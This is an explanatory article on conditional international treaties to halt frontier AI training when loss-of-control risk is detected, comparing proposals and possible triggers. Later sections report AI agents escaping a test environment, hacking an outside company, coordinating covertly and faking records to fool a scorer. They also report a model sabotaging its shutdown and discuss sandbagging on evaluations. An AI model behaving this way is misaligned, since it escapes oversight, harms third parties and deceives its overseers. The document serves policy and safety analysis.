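# Conditional treaties to halt frontier AI training when loss-of-control risk is detected

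## What a conditional halt treaty is and where the idea came from

A conditional halt treaty is an agreement between states to stop training the most capable AI systems once a named authority declares that people are close to losing control of them. Until then, companies remain free to train as before. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, made the best-known proposal in 2024.

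Suppose the United States and China both ratify such a treaty. For the first two years, the treaty's dormant period, laboratories in both countries continue to train and sell new models, and public testing bodies continue to examine them. Then one of these bodies finds that a new model can copy itself to outside servers and keep the copies running when its operators try to delete them. The testers report this, and the authority named in the treaty declares the trigger. Both governments must then order every company on their territory to stop frontier training, including those whose own models showed no such ability.

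### Basic terms

Modern AI systems are large neural networks. Training runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, a little at each step. Frontier training means training, or further training, systems at or beyond the highest level of capability reached so far. Only a few projects qualify at any time. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues expected the handful of systems that developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers to have the most hazardous and least predictable abilities.

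The usual measure of a training run is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which rules apply. Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can calculate a run's compute before training begins. However, a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year as training algorithms become more efficient. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 per year. At that rate, a run just under the limit three years from now would match a run with about sixteen times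 as much compute today.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Autonomous systems with goals that nobody intended might win people's trust, acquire money, break into computers and copy themselves across server networks as computer worms do. People could also give up control gradually, as companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because human checking is slow and expensive, and those that keep the checks lose out to competitors. A treaty triggered by a test result addresses a takeover by rogue systems, but a gradual handover might never produce a result for a tester to report.

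An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. AI safety institutes, whatever their official names, are public bodies that run these tests on advanced systems. Britain, the United States, China and other countries have set them up. Evaluations are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out, because a system that doesn't show an ability in a test may show it in a slightly different setting or with better tools.

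### Three things called a pause

An immediate pause would start on a set date, without waiting for any further finding of danger. Its supporters think AI development is already too dangerous to continue, or will be before anyone can react. The activist group PauseAI, which wants a treaty to stop development worldwide, holds this position.

A conditional halt starts when there is a finding about AI itself. People who disagree about how dangerous today's systems are can still accept such a halt if they agree on what would count as dangerous.

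One kind of conditional pledge is to pause if rivals do. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it would slow down or pause only if other frontier laboratories did so under verifiable conditions, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reported.

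Worry about danger may lead a company to promise that it will stop training if its rivals do, but evidence of danger does not trigger that promise. If an institute finds a model that resists shutdown and no rival stops, every company can keep its promise and continue training. Under a conditional halt treaty, each state commits when it signs, on the understanding that the others are bound too. After that, such a finding is enough to trigger the halt.

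### The 2023 pause debate

The public argument began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. The letter set no condition for starting the pause because its signatories believed limits were already needed.

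That September, a group of forecasters, researchers and activists held an online debate about pausing AI. All of them thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was. The blogger Scott Alexander sorted their positions in *Pause For Thought*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He noted that the organizers found nobody to defend the letter's six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, so a pause of that length would have changed little.

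Some thought the pause would do harm, partly because of compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends companies can make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in smaller steps, which are easier to study and correct. This matters more the longer the pause lasts. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year while spending on the largest training runs tripled, so the compute used in the largest run grew about 4.2 times a year. If both trends continued during a pause, the first run after six months would use about twice as much compute as the last run before it, and the first run after three years would use more than seventy times as much. The objection is therefore weak against the pause the letter proposed and much stronger against an open-ended halt, unless the halt also limits data center construction.

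The other reason was competition. If one country pauses and its competitor does not, the competitor catches up. Within a country, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

These objections led to what Alexander called the surgical pause, the closest precursor of the conditional treaty. Its supporters wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous, because alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) goes better when researchers have advanced models to experiment on. They also wanted to match the pause's length to the lead over less careful rivals. If the lead was two years, Alexander wrote, the right length would be 1.9999 years. He acknowledged the flaw that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Proponents answered that one should make conservative guesses about both. The surgical pause needed no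 treaty, since a single leading laboratory could use its own lead to work on safety, though coordination would allow more time.

In the same debate, David Manheim instead proposed a pause until governments had set up a monitoring agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. Nora Belrose opposed any pause. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would train on hardware in countries outside the agreement, that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and that the decision to lift the pause would become a political fight largely unrelated to the state of safety research. Matthew Barnett warned that temporary bans tend to stay in force after the reason for them is gone.

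Belrose's predictions are about what happens during a pause, so they apply fully to a conditional treaty, but only after it is triggered. The case for a total stop is a more fundamental objection to a conditional treaty, because a capable system might deceive its examiners or do damage from inside the test environment. If so, it would be a mistake to wait for a test result before halting training.

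Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later sided with those who had wanted to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His company is one of those that would have had to stop, so he is not a neutral judge, but supporters of the surgical pause had already made the same argument at the time.

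### If-then commitments

The surgical pause lacked a way to recognize the right moment to pause. In the same year, people working on company safety policies were developing one, the if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or risk appears. Transformer credits the idea to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and the British government, among others.

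Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors brought the idea to a wide scientific readership in a Science paper in May 2024. They wanted governance that could cope with a sudden breakthrough and was politically feasible despite disagreement about when one would come. They proposed "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with strict requirements that would take effect if AI advanced fast and relax if progress slowed. The paper's if-then commitments were for companies, as a stopgap until regulation was complete. Governments were to prepare both to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities.

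In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues refused to presume powerful frontier systems safe until proven unsafe. They put the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show in a structured argument that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. A treaty that lets training continue until an institute detects danger would conflict with this position by reversing the burden, at least during the dormant period. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that decisions that depend on a system not having crossed a red line need large safety margins, so a treaty that followed their reasoning would have to set its trigger well short of the danger.

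Karnofsky set out the mechanics in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In the general form he gave, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and if necessary must delay deployment or development until it does. His example was a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, an ability he called the tripwire. A developer whose model reached it would have to make sure that users could not extract the advice and that terrorists could not steal the model's weights. A developer who could not do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

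The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, set them the task, and compare them with a control group that has no AI. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky described substitutes, from most to least expensive. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. A human expert can play the part of the AI in a chat channel, which shows where advice helps most and produces transcripts for automated tests. Testers can also give the model written questions in biology and chemistry. Most evaluations in 2024 were of this last kind, and they are informative mainly when the model fails. A model that cannot answer the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but correct answers do not show that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore proposed a buffer, with precautions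 starting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

Karnofsky thought such commitments could appeal both to people who expected the dangerous capability soon and to people who expected it late or never, since the skeptics would be agreeing to little more than running tests. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published voluntary frameworks of this sort. Karnofsky saw regulators as possible enforcers, but he had also warned in *We're Not Ready* that loosely drafted rules could work like an honor system, in which the people most worried about the risks drop out of AI development and the least worried race ahead.

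### From companies to states

In November 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory extended the idea to international law in a TIME article. Citing the Science paper, it proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty whose members, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training if AI came too close to loss of control. The AI safety institutes would decide how close was too close. The Observatory distinguished this from PauseAI's treaty on political grounds, arguing that many people would not accept a pause when the missing pieces of human-level AI might still be years away. But it also argued that a single breakthrough, comparable to the invention of the transformer architecture in 2017, might close the gap within a few months of training. Governments could not negotiate a treaty in that time, so it said they should agree on one beforehand. *International Agreements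 on AI Safety* (2025) discusses the proposal at greater length.

The move to a treaty changed the consequence and the condition as well as the parties. Under the treaty developers must halt, whereas in Karnofsky's scheme crossing a tripwire usually means they must have safeguards in place, and they stop only if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky's tripwire was an ability that people might misuse, which could at least in principle be tested in an experiment with novices and a control group. The treaty's condition is the risk of losing control of an AI system, and nobody can stage a loss of control and count the outcomes. Bengio and colleagues had added that tests of behavior may fail on advanced systems, which might act differently when under evaluation. The Observatory acknowledged that it would remain difficult to decide how close is too close, but argued that someone would have to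 do so.

### The position in December 2026

No such treaty exists. It has become harder to say, as the Observatory did in 2024, that all current AI is far below the level of loss of control. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the episode led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

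By the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international effort. The signatories asked for the technical and governance tools that would make slowing down possible, but did not call on any company to slow down at that point (Fortune, 2026). According to the letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the world lacks those tools today.

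Amodei's September essay went further. He called for slower progress now, through outside evaluators working inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call, while policymakers were divided. In November Amodei followed the essay with principles for American legislation. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also revealed a training delay. The nearest thing to a negotiation between governments is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China agreed to in September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super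 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

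## What the published proposals would require

The Existential Risk Observatory has published two versions of its proposed treaty, four months apart. Under both, governments must stop training if public AI safety institutes find danger. The versions differ in what they would require before that finding, and apparently in how much training would stop after it.

### The 2024 article

The main duty in the version that the Existential Risk Observatory published in TIME in November 2024 is to halt "potentially unsafe training" once the treaty is triggered. The Observatory listed no audits, reporting rules or compute threshold that would apply before then. It expected signatories to check on each other and to keep others from building uncontrollable AI, because they would have an interest in doing so after signing.

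"Potentially unsafe" could cover almost any training, but the article contains two exceptions. Systems built for a single task, such as climate modeling or drug discovery, would be unaffected. Developers could also continue with more general systems if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below a very low threshold. The Observatory suggested 0.002%. On the most natural reading, the halt would apply to every general-purpose system whose developer had not shown it to be safe. Developers would therefore bear the burden of proof during the halt, whereas the institutes bear it during the dormant period.

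This proposal appeared as a magazine article. When the Observatory reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, one reader asked for draft treaty language and learned that none was public yet. Another asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop", and how states would verify each other's compliance. The article has no answer to either question. It also has no rule for disagreements among institutes, no deadline for governments to act, and no way to resume normal training unless the developer itself demonstrates safety.

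### The 2025 provisions

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, published in March 2025 by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, fills in part of this. It reviews other proposals and ends with a list of provisions for the treaty.

The first is a compute threshold above which developers come under supervision. The AI safety institutes would set it, revise it and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other measures. Scholefield and her co-authors chose no number. The treaty proposals they reviewed set thresholds that differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10²¹ FLOP in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10²⁵ FLOP in PauseAI's. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be far above the lower threshold but below the higher one. Some researchers would count only the initial training run toward the threshold,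 while others would add later training and the computation a model uses when it answers. If the institutes counted only the initial run, a developer could stop just below the threshold and improve the model afterwards without supervision.

Developers above the threshold would have to let auditors examine their models during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Institutes or other public bodies would run some of these tests themselves, with grey-box or white-box access. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the weights, follow the network's internal activity and train the model further. Grey-box access allows some of this, while black-box access only lets an auditor use the model as a customer would. The institutes could also demand a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Bengio and colleagues wanted from developers, but a developer might never have to write one.

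Other audits would examine the company rather than the model. Accredited private firms could check its information security, since thieves who stole a model's weights could remove the model's safeguards. The firms could also check its governance, meaning its procedures for managing risk and its safety culture (the priority that the organization and its staff give to safety). Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report, as far as they could, how much compute each one used. Governments would monitor the supply of AI chips, and an international body might carry out inspections.

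The treaty would "ideally" cover military as well as civilian systems, and governments as well as companies, which would be hard to achieve. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run tests that need deep access and security clearance only on its own country's models, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. For a Chinese military model, the United States would depend on a Chinese institute's report.

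Several of the proposals that Scholefield and her co-authors reviewed would let an international laboratory train systems that nobody else may train, but their own proposal makes no such exception. A joint laboratory could remove the pressure to race, but people could still lose control of its models.

Enforcement stays with the member states, and no international body could shut down a training run itself. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development pauses.

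### What would lie dormant

The pause is the only one of the 2025 version's duties that depends on a finding of danger. The audits, customer checks and chip monitoring would apply from the start to every developer above the threshold. In the TIME version, almost everything would take effect only after such a finding.

This weakens one of the Observatory's arguments. In the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), Barten said that people who doubt AI will soon become so capable have no rational reason to refuse to sign. That is nearly right for the TIME version, since a government that expects the condition never to arise gives up little by promising to act on it. Under the 2025 provisions, the same government would expect no protection from the treaty but would still have to open its laboratories, perhaps including military ones, to auditors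 and keep records of who uses its data centers for as long as the treaty lasted.

But the dormant duty could hardly work without the standing ones. Institutes cannot judge a model they have not examined, and a government cannot quickly stop training runs it does not know about. States that signed the TIME version would still have to build most of this machinery, either during the dormant period or in a hurry after the alarm.

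Under the 2025 treaty, institutes would also make a new judgement for each model above the threshold, and perhaps several during one training run, so there would be no single day on which the treaty's restrictions were triggered. The grounds for a pause are also wider, covering malicious use and other malfunctions as well as loss of control. States would have to pause a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon even if its developer had it fully under control. The first pause could come within months, and pauses might become fairly routine.

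How often training would be paused depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the provisions leave unclear. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the states' duty to pause begins when institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Many tests will support neither conclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* records the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A treaty text would therefore have to specify which standard applies. If training must stop whenever an institute is unconvinced, the treaty comes close to a ban above the threshold until someone can demonstrate safety. If a pause requires a positive finding of danger, training continues through every inconclusive result.

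### One model or all frontier training

The trigger in the TIME version stops all potentially unsafe training in every member state, whereas under the 2025 provisions the states pause development of the model that failed its audit. If an institute found that one company's new model could copy itself to outside servers, the 2025 provisions, read literally, would stop that company's work on that model. A rival with a similar model could continue until its own audit produced the same finding.

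Pausing one model costs much less, so institutes might be more willing to order it. But it would also punish the company whose auditors looked hardest, and competitors a few weeks behind might be using the same methods. The provisions also cover only development. They have no rule about copies of the model that customers already use or the developer has stored, although those copies would be the immediate problem if the model could escape its operators.

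The Existential Risk Observatory's descriptions leave the treaty's scope unclear. In announcing the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Observatory called the treaty a proposal to "pause AI" when institutes find its risks unacceptable, which sounds like a general halt. It also said that the treaty did not cover the gradual handover of decisions to AI, and that a later framework convention might address such risks.

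Two months later, in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, Barten spoke of pausing the training runs of dangerous models. He also gave a condition missing from the 2025 provisions. The pause would apply if AI came too close to loss of control or another major threat and nobody had conclusively solved alignment. This suggests when a pause might end, although a conclusive solution is a demanding requirement. Barten left open the detail of whether a network of institutes or one global organization should decide, but he was clear that states should sign now rather than hold a finished text until danger appears.

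### Other designs with a trigger

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme for companies that develop frontier models. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, evaluations for dangerous capabilities would determine whether a company may develop a model further or deploy it. These capabilities may include deception, cyberattack, self-copying and the ability to develop AI. The Observatory's provisions use the institutes' overall judgement of risk instead of such a list. That judgement can cover dangers nobody thought to list, but it is harder for a developer or a government to predict.

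The think tank CIGI, the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, published a more elaborate design. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed a treaty that fixes general aims and leaves specific duties to separate agreements called protocols. The protocol on safety would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Systems with a negligible risk to global public safety need no common rules.
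- Developers and users of systems with a manageable risk need a license that meets common standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run systems with a tolerable risk.
- Nobody may develop a system with an unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

The top-tier ban works like a conditional halt because it takes effect only when an existing or proposed system belongs in that tier. Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate this with two futures. The top tier stays empty if AI advances slowly and methods of control improve. If AI advances quickly and nobody finds a reliable way to control it, even the joint laboratory does not train the most powerful models it could.

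In this scheme, a political council decides how much risk the world should accept, and a scientific commission estimates how much risk a given type of system carries. The Observatory assigns both questions to the institutes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that scientists who cannot agree on inconclusive tests produce a range of estimates, and that regulators be guided by the most cautious ones. Because the tiers apply to proposed systems as well as existing ones, a ban could begin before training, when no model exists that could escape. But the commission would then have no model to test, and would have to rely on indirect signs such as planned compute and the number of parameters.

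*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two rival governments should agree in advance on when to slow or pause AI development, rather than try to negotiate its pace or agree on values. Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and formerly chaired Israel's authority against money laundering and terror financing. Her early warning signs include fast growth in the share of AI research that AI performs by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual jumps in computing use, and practices that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing. When the signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, the parties would slow or pause specified steps of development before anyone reaches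 it.

Wagman's trigger therefore depends on how fast capabilities advance relative to safeguards. Better safeguards could postpone the brake even while capabilities grew, and a stall in safety research could bring it closer. The trigger would also act earlier than a test for loss of control, since she thinks it may be too late to intervene once a model can evade control. Some of the early signs may already be present. Wagman cites the escape of OpenAI's agents, in which, she writes, they tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Her list gives no numerical thresholds, so negotiators would have to decide how much worse than this things must get to trigger the brake. If they decided that the sign had already appeared, the brake might apply as soon as the treaty took effect.

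"Pacing the Frontier" asks for the tools to slow down but does not say what finding would oblige anyone to use them. Its request would fit any of these designs, since each needs ways to see what laboratories are training and to make them stop.

### A draft with limits from the first day

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans) the most likely route to human extinction, published a draft agreement whose training limits would apply whether or not tests had detected a loss-of-control risk. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft prohibits all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. With 10 trillion tokens of training data, this allows a model of about 17 billion parameters. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much compute, so the agreement would immediately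 stop all frontier training.

The limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model, is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Without it, companies could keep making large improvements to the models they already had. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP and obtain approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. States would also have to move any group of AI chips above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities.

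The draft does contain a small-scale trigger. A joint technical body would monitor the training runs above 10²² FLOP that remain legal, and it could pause one if its findings were alarming. In an emergency, its director-general could also change the main thresholds for up to thirty days before needing approval from an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Under both MIRI's draft and the Observatory's 2025 provisions, inspectors examine training and can have it stopped. The Observatory's inspectors would examine the most capable models in the world, but MIRI's would examine models well behind those that already exist, so missing a warning sign would matter much less under MIRI's draft.

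With a limit in FLOP, governments also don't have to argue about how close loss of control is. But the limit stops large training runs whether or not they are dangerous, except for specialized ones that the technical body authorizes, such as for medicine. It also becomes less effective as algorithms and chips improve. MIRI's proposal therefore provides for revised thresholds and for restrictions on research into more efficient training and better AI chips, which the Observatory's provisions lack. It also goes further on enforcement, allowing members to carry out targeted cyber or military operations if other measures fail against facilities that are developing superintelligence, including those outside the agreement.

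In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) describe an agreement with no fixed end date, whose limits would hold until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. They believe it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

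| Proposal | What triggers the halt | Who decides | What stops | Who must comply | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME (2024) | AI too close to loss of control; distance left open | AI safety institutes; no rule for disagreements | "Potentially unsafe" training, but not single-task AI | Signatories, at least the United States and China | Left open, except that a developer can show its own model is safe |
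| *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) | Unacceptable risk from a model above a compute threshold; both levels left open | AI safety institutes; no rule for disagreements | Apparently only that model's development; no rule for existing copies | Member states, at least the United States and China; military systems "ideally" | Left open |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) | Unacceptable assessed risk; method of measurement left to future science | Council sets risk levels and commission assesses systems; no voting rule | Development of any system at that level, even in the joint laboratory | A core group at first, eventually all states | When safety and control mechanisms make the risk tolerable |
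| Wagman (2026) | Early signs that a dangerous capability is outpacing safeguards; no figures | Evaluators inside companies could supply part of the evidence | Specified development steps, which slow or pause | The United States and China | By implication, when safeguards catch up |
| MIRI (2025) | None; limits apply at once | Executive council, by unanimity, with a technical body that updates thresholds | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³ FLOP and some research | The United States and China at first, then others | When AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks |

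Among these designs, the one by Cass-Beggs and colleagues comes closest to a procedure for ending a halt. Its commission would keep reassessing each type of system, so a breakthrough in safety research could move a system out of the top tier through the same process that put it there. In MIRI's draft, the technical body could raise the limits, but either the American or the Chinese government could veto the change and so keep the halt in force on its own. Under the Observatory's 2025 provisions, the institutes would presumably lift a pause by changing their finding, but no provision requires them to retest a paused model or gives its developer the right to request a retest.

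## Defining the trigger

The AI safety institutes would need a working definition of loss of control to decide when a system is too close to it, and the existing definitions conflict. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, covers systems that disobey human instructions or operate beyond their intended scope. Read literally, this definition could halt training because a chatbot ignored its user. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reserves the term for a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. If that state were the trigger, the halt would come too late for the operator to correct the system. The term also appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the code of practice under the EU AI Act (Apollo Research, *The Loss of Control Playbook*,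 2025).

Treaty drafters need an observable sign between these extremes. The candidates are a dangerous capability, actual misbehavior, fast progress, a large amount of compute, and a high estimated probability of catastrophe. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how differently these triggers would work.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that drove the incident was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but it let them install software from Artifactory, a package repository that ran on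 OpenAI's servers and could reach the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when agents in training runs began to leave each other messages in the repository and to send internet requests through it. After heavy agent traffic caused an outage on 4 July, security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the repository. This also wiped the messages, but the people leading the response did not realize that agents had been communicating. On 8 July, agents in the ExploitGym runs set up a new message board. By 11 July they were running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and a day later they had administrator-level access to several of its clusters. They then broke back into OpenAI's network. On 19 July they took over a research cluster there, and the same day a security alert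 led OpenAI to start stopping the runs.

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the same day as a 91-page outside analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time took part.

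The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to get the answers. They had already worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents faked the record of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials meant to fool the scorer, not people.

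The investigation did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. An authority deciding whether to halt training everywhere would want to know all of this. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

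### A dangerous capability

A capability trigger takes effect when a model is able to do something that would make it hard to control, even if it has never done it. Testers might check whether a model can rent a server, copy its weights there and keep the copy running, or whether it can carry out an AI research project without help. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists agreed on five such red lines. They cover self-copying or self-improvement without human approval, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, damaging cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of these.

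Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements about how such thresholds should work, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that red lines should determine whether development pauses scored 0.93. The statement that thresholds should also take a developer's safeguards into account scored 0.50, and few others in the survey divided the experts as much. A treaty would therefore find more support if a capability triggered it regardless of safeguards, but it would then stop even developers who had the capability well contained.

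A capability trigger can act before any harm occurs, though usually after the capable model exists. A developer could avoid setting it off by testing with poor tools or too little computing time, and a model could fail the tests on purpose. The threshold is also hard to set. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and remove it, though it expected robustness to increase substantially within months. A treaty might therefore have applied by March 2026 if its trigger were the ability to start a rogue deployment, but not if its trigger were the ability to sustain one.

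The July incident would also have crossed some red lines but not others. The attack did not depend on self-copying, since OpenAI had launched the agents' runs, and the attack lost its main coordinators when their runs ended. The agents did gain power that nobody had given them. The red line on cyberattacks concerns the ability to cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm without human direction. The actual damage was minimal, so a trigger based on losses would not have fired. But agents with administrator access to a company's clusters could have done much more damage, so a trigger based on ability probably would have fired.

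### Observed misbehavior

A trigger could instead depend on what AI systems have done. This avoids arguments about hypothetical abilities, but minor misbehavior is common. In an experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a task and then tried to shut down its test environment. The model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Stating more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it in some models. If resistance to shutdown had been the trigger, o3 would have met it in 2025 without harming anyone. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

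A misbehavior trigger therefore needs a measure of severity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose levels from 0 to 5, based on seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- pursuit of a goal that differs from the intended one
- gradual drift in behavior

Level 1 means the signs have appeared only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 4 covers systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms. Its definition also lists widespread incidents in commercial use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but it is unclear how many of these conditions must hold.

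The OpenAI incident does not fit clearly into one level of the scale, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published five months earlier. The agents were in an evaluation and mostly ran on a model without customers, which suggests Level 1. But they broke into a real company, acquired credentials, faked records and coordinated to get around human controls, which fits much of Level 4. A treaty that used this scale would have to specify whether an evaluation still counts as controlled once its agents have escaped.

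Misbehavior can give early warning if someone is watching for it. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company later ran the current version on the records and found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

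A company could keep such a trigger from firing by monitoring less, reporting late, or choosing favorable test conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround models in ChatGPT. Both results are correct, so a treaty has to specify which one counts. For loss of control inside a laboratory, the result without these customer safeguards is the relevant one, because developers often run new models without them.

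### The speed of progress

A trigger like Wagman's, which compares how fast capabilities and safeguards advance, could take effect earlier than any other trigger based on evidence about AI itself, because it doesn't require a dangerous model to exist first. Institutes could measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need, or the share of a company's AI research that AI does by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

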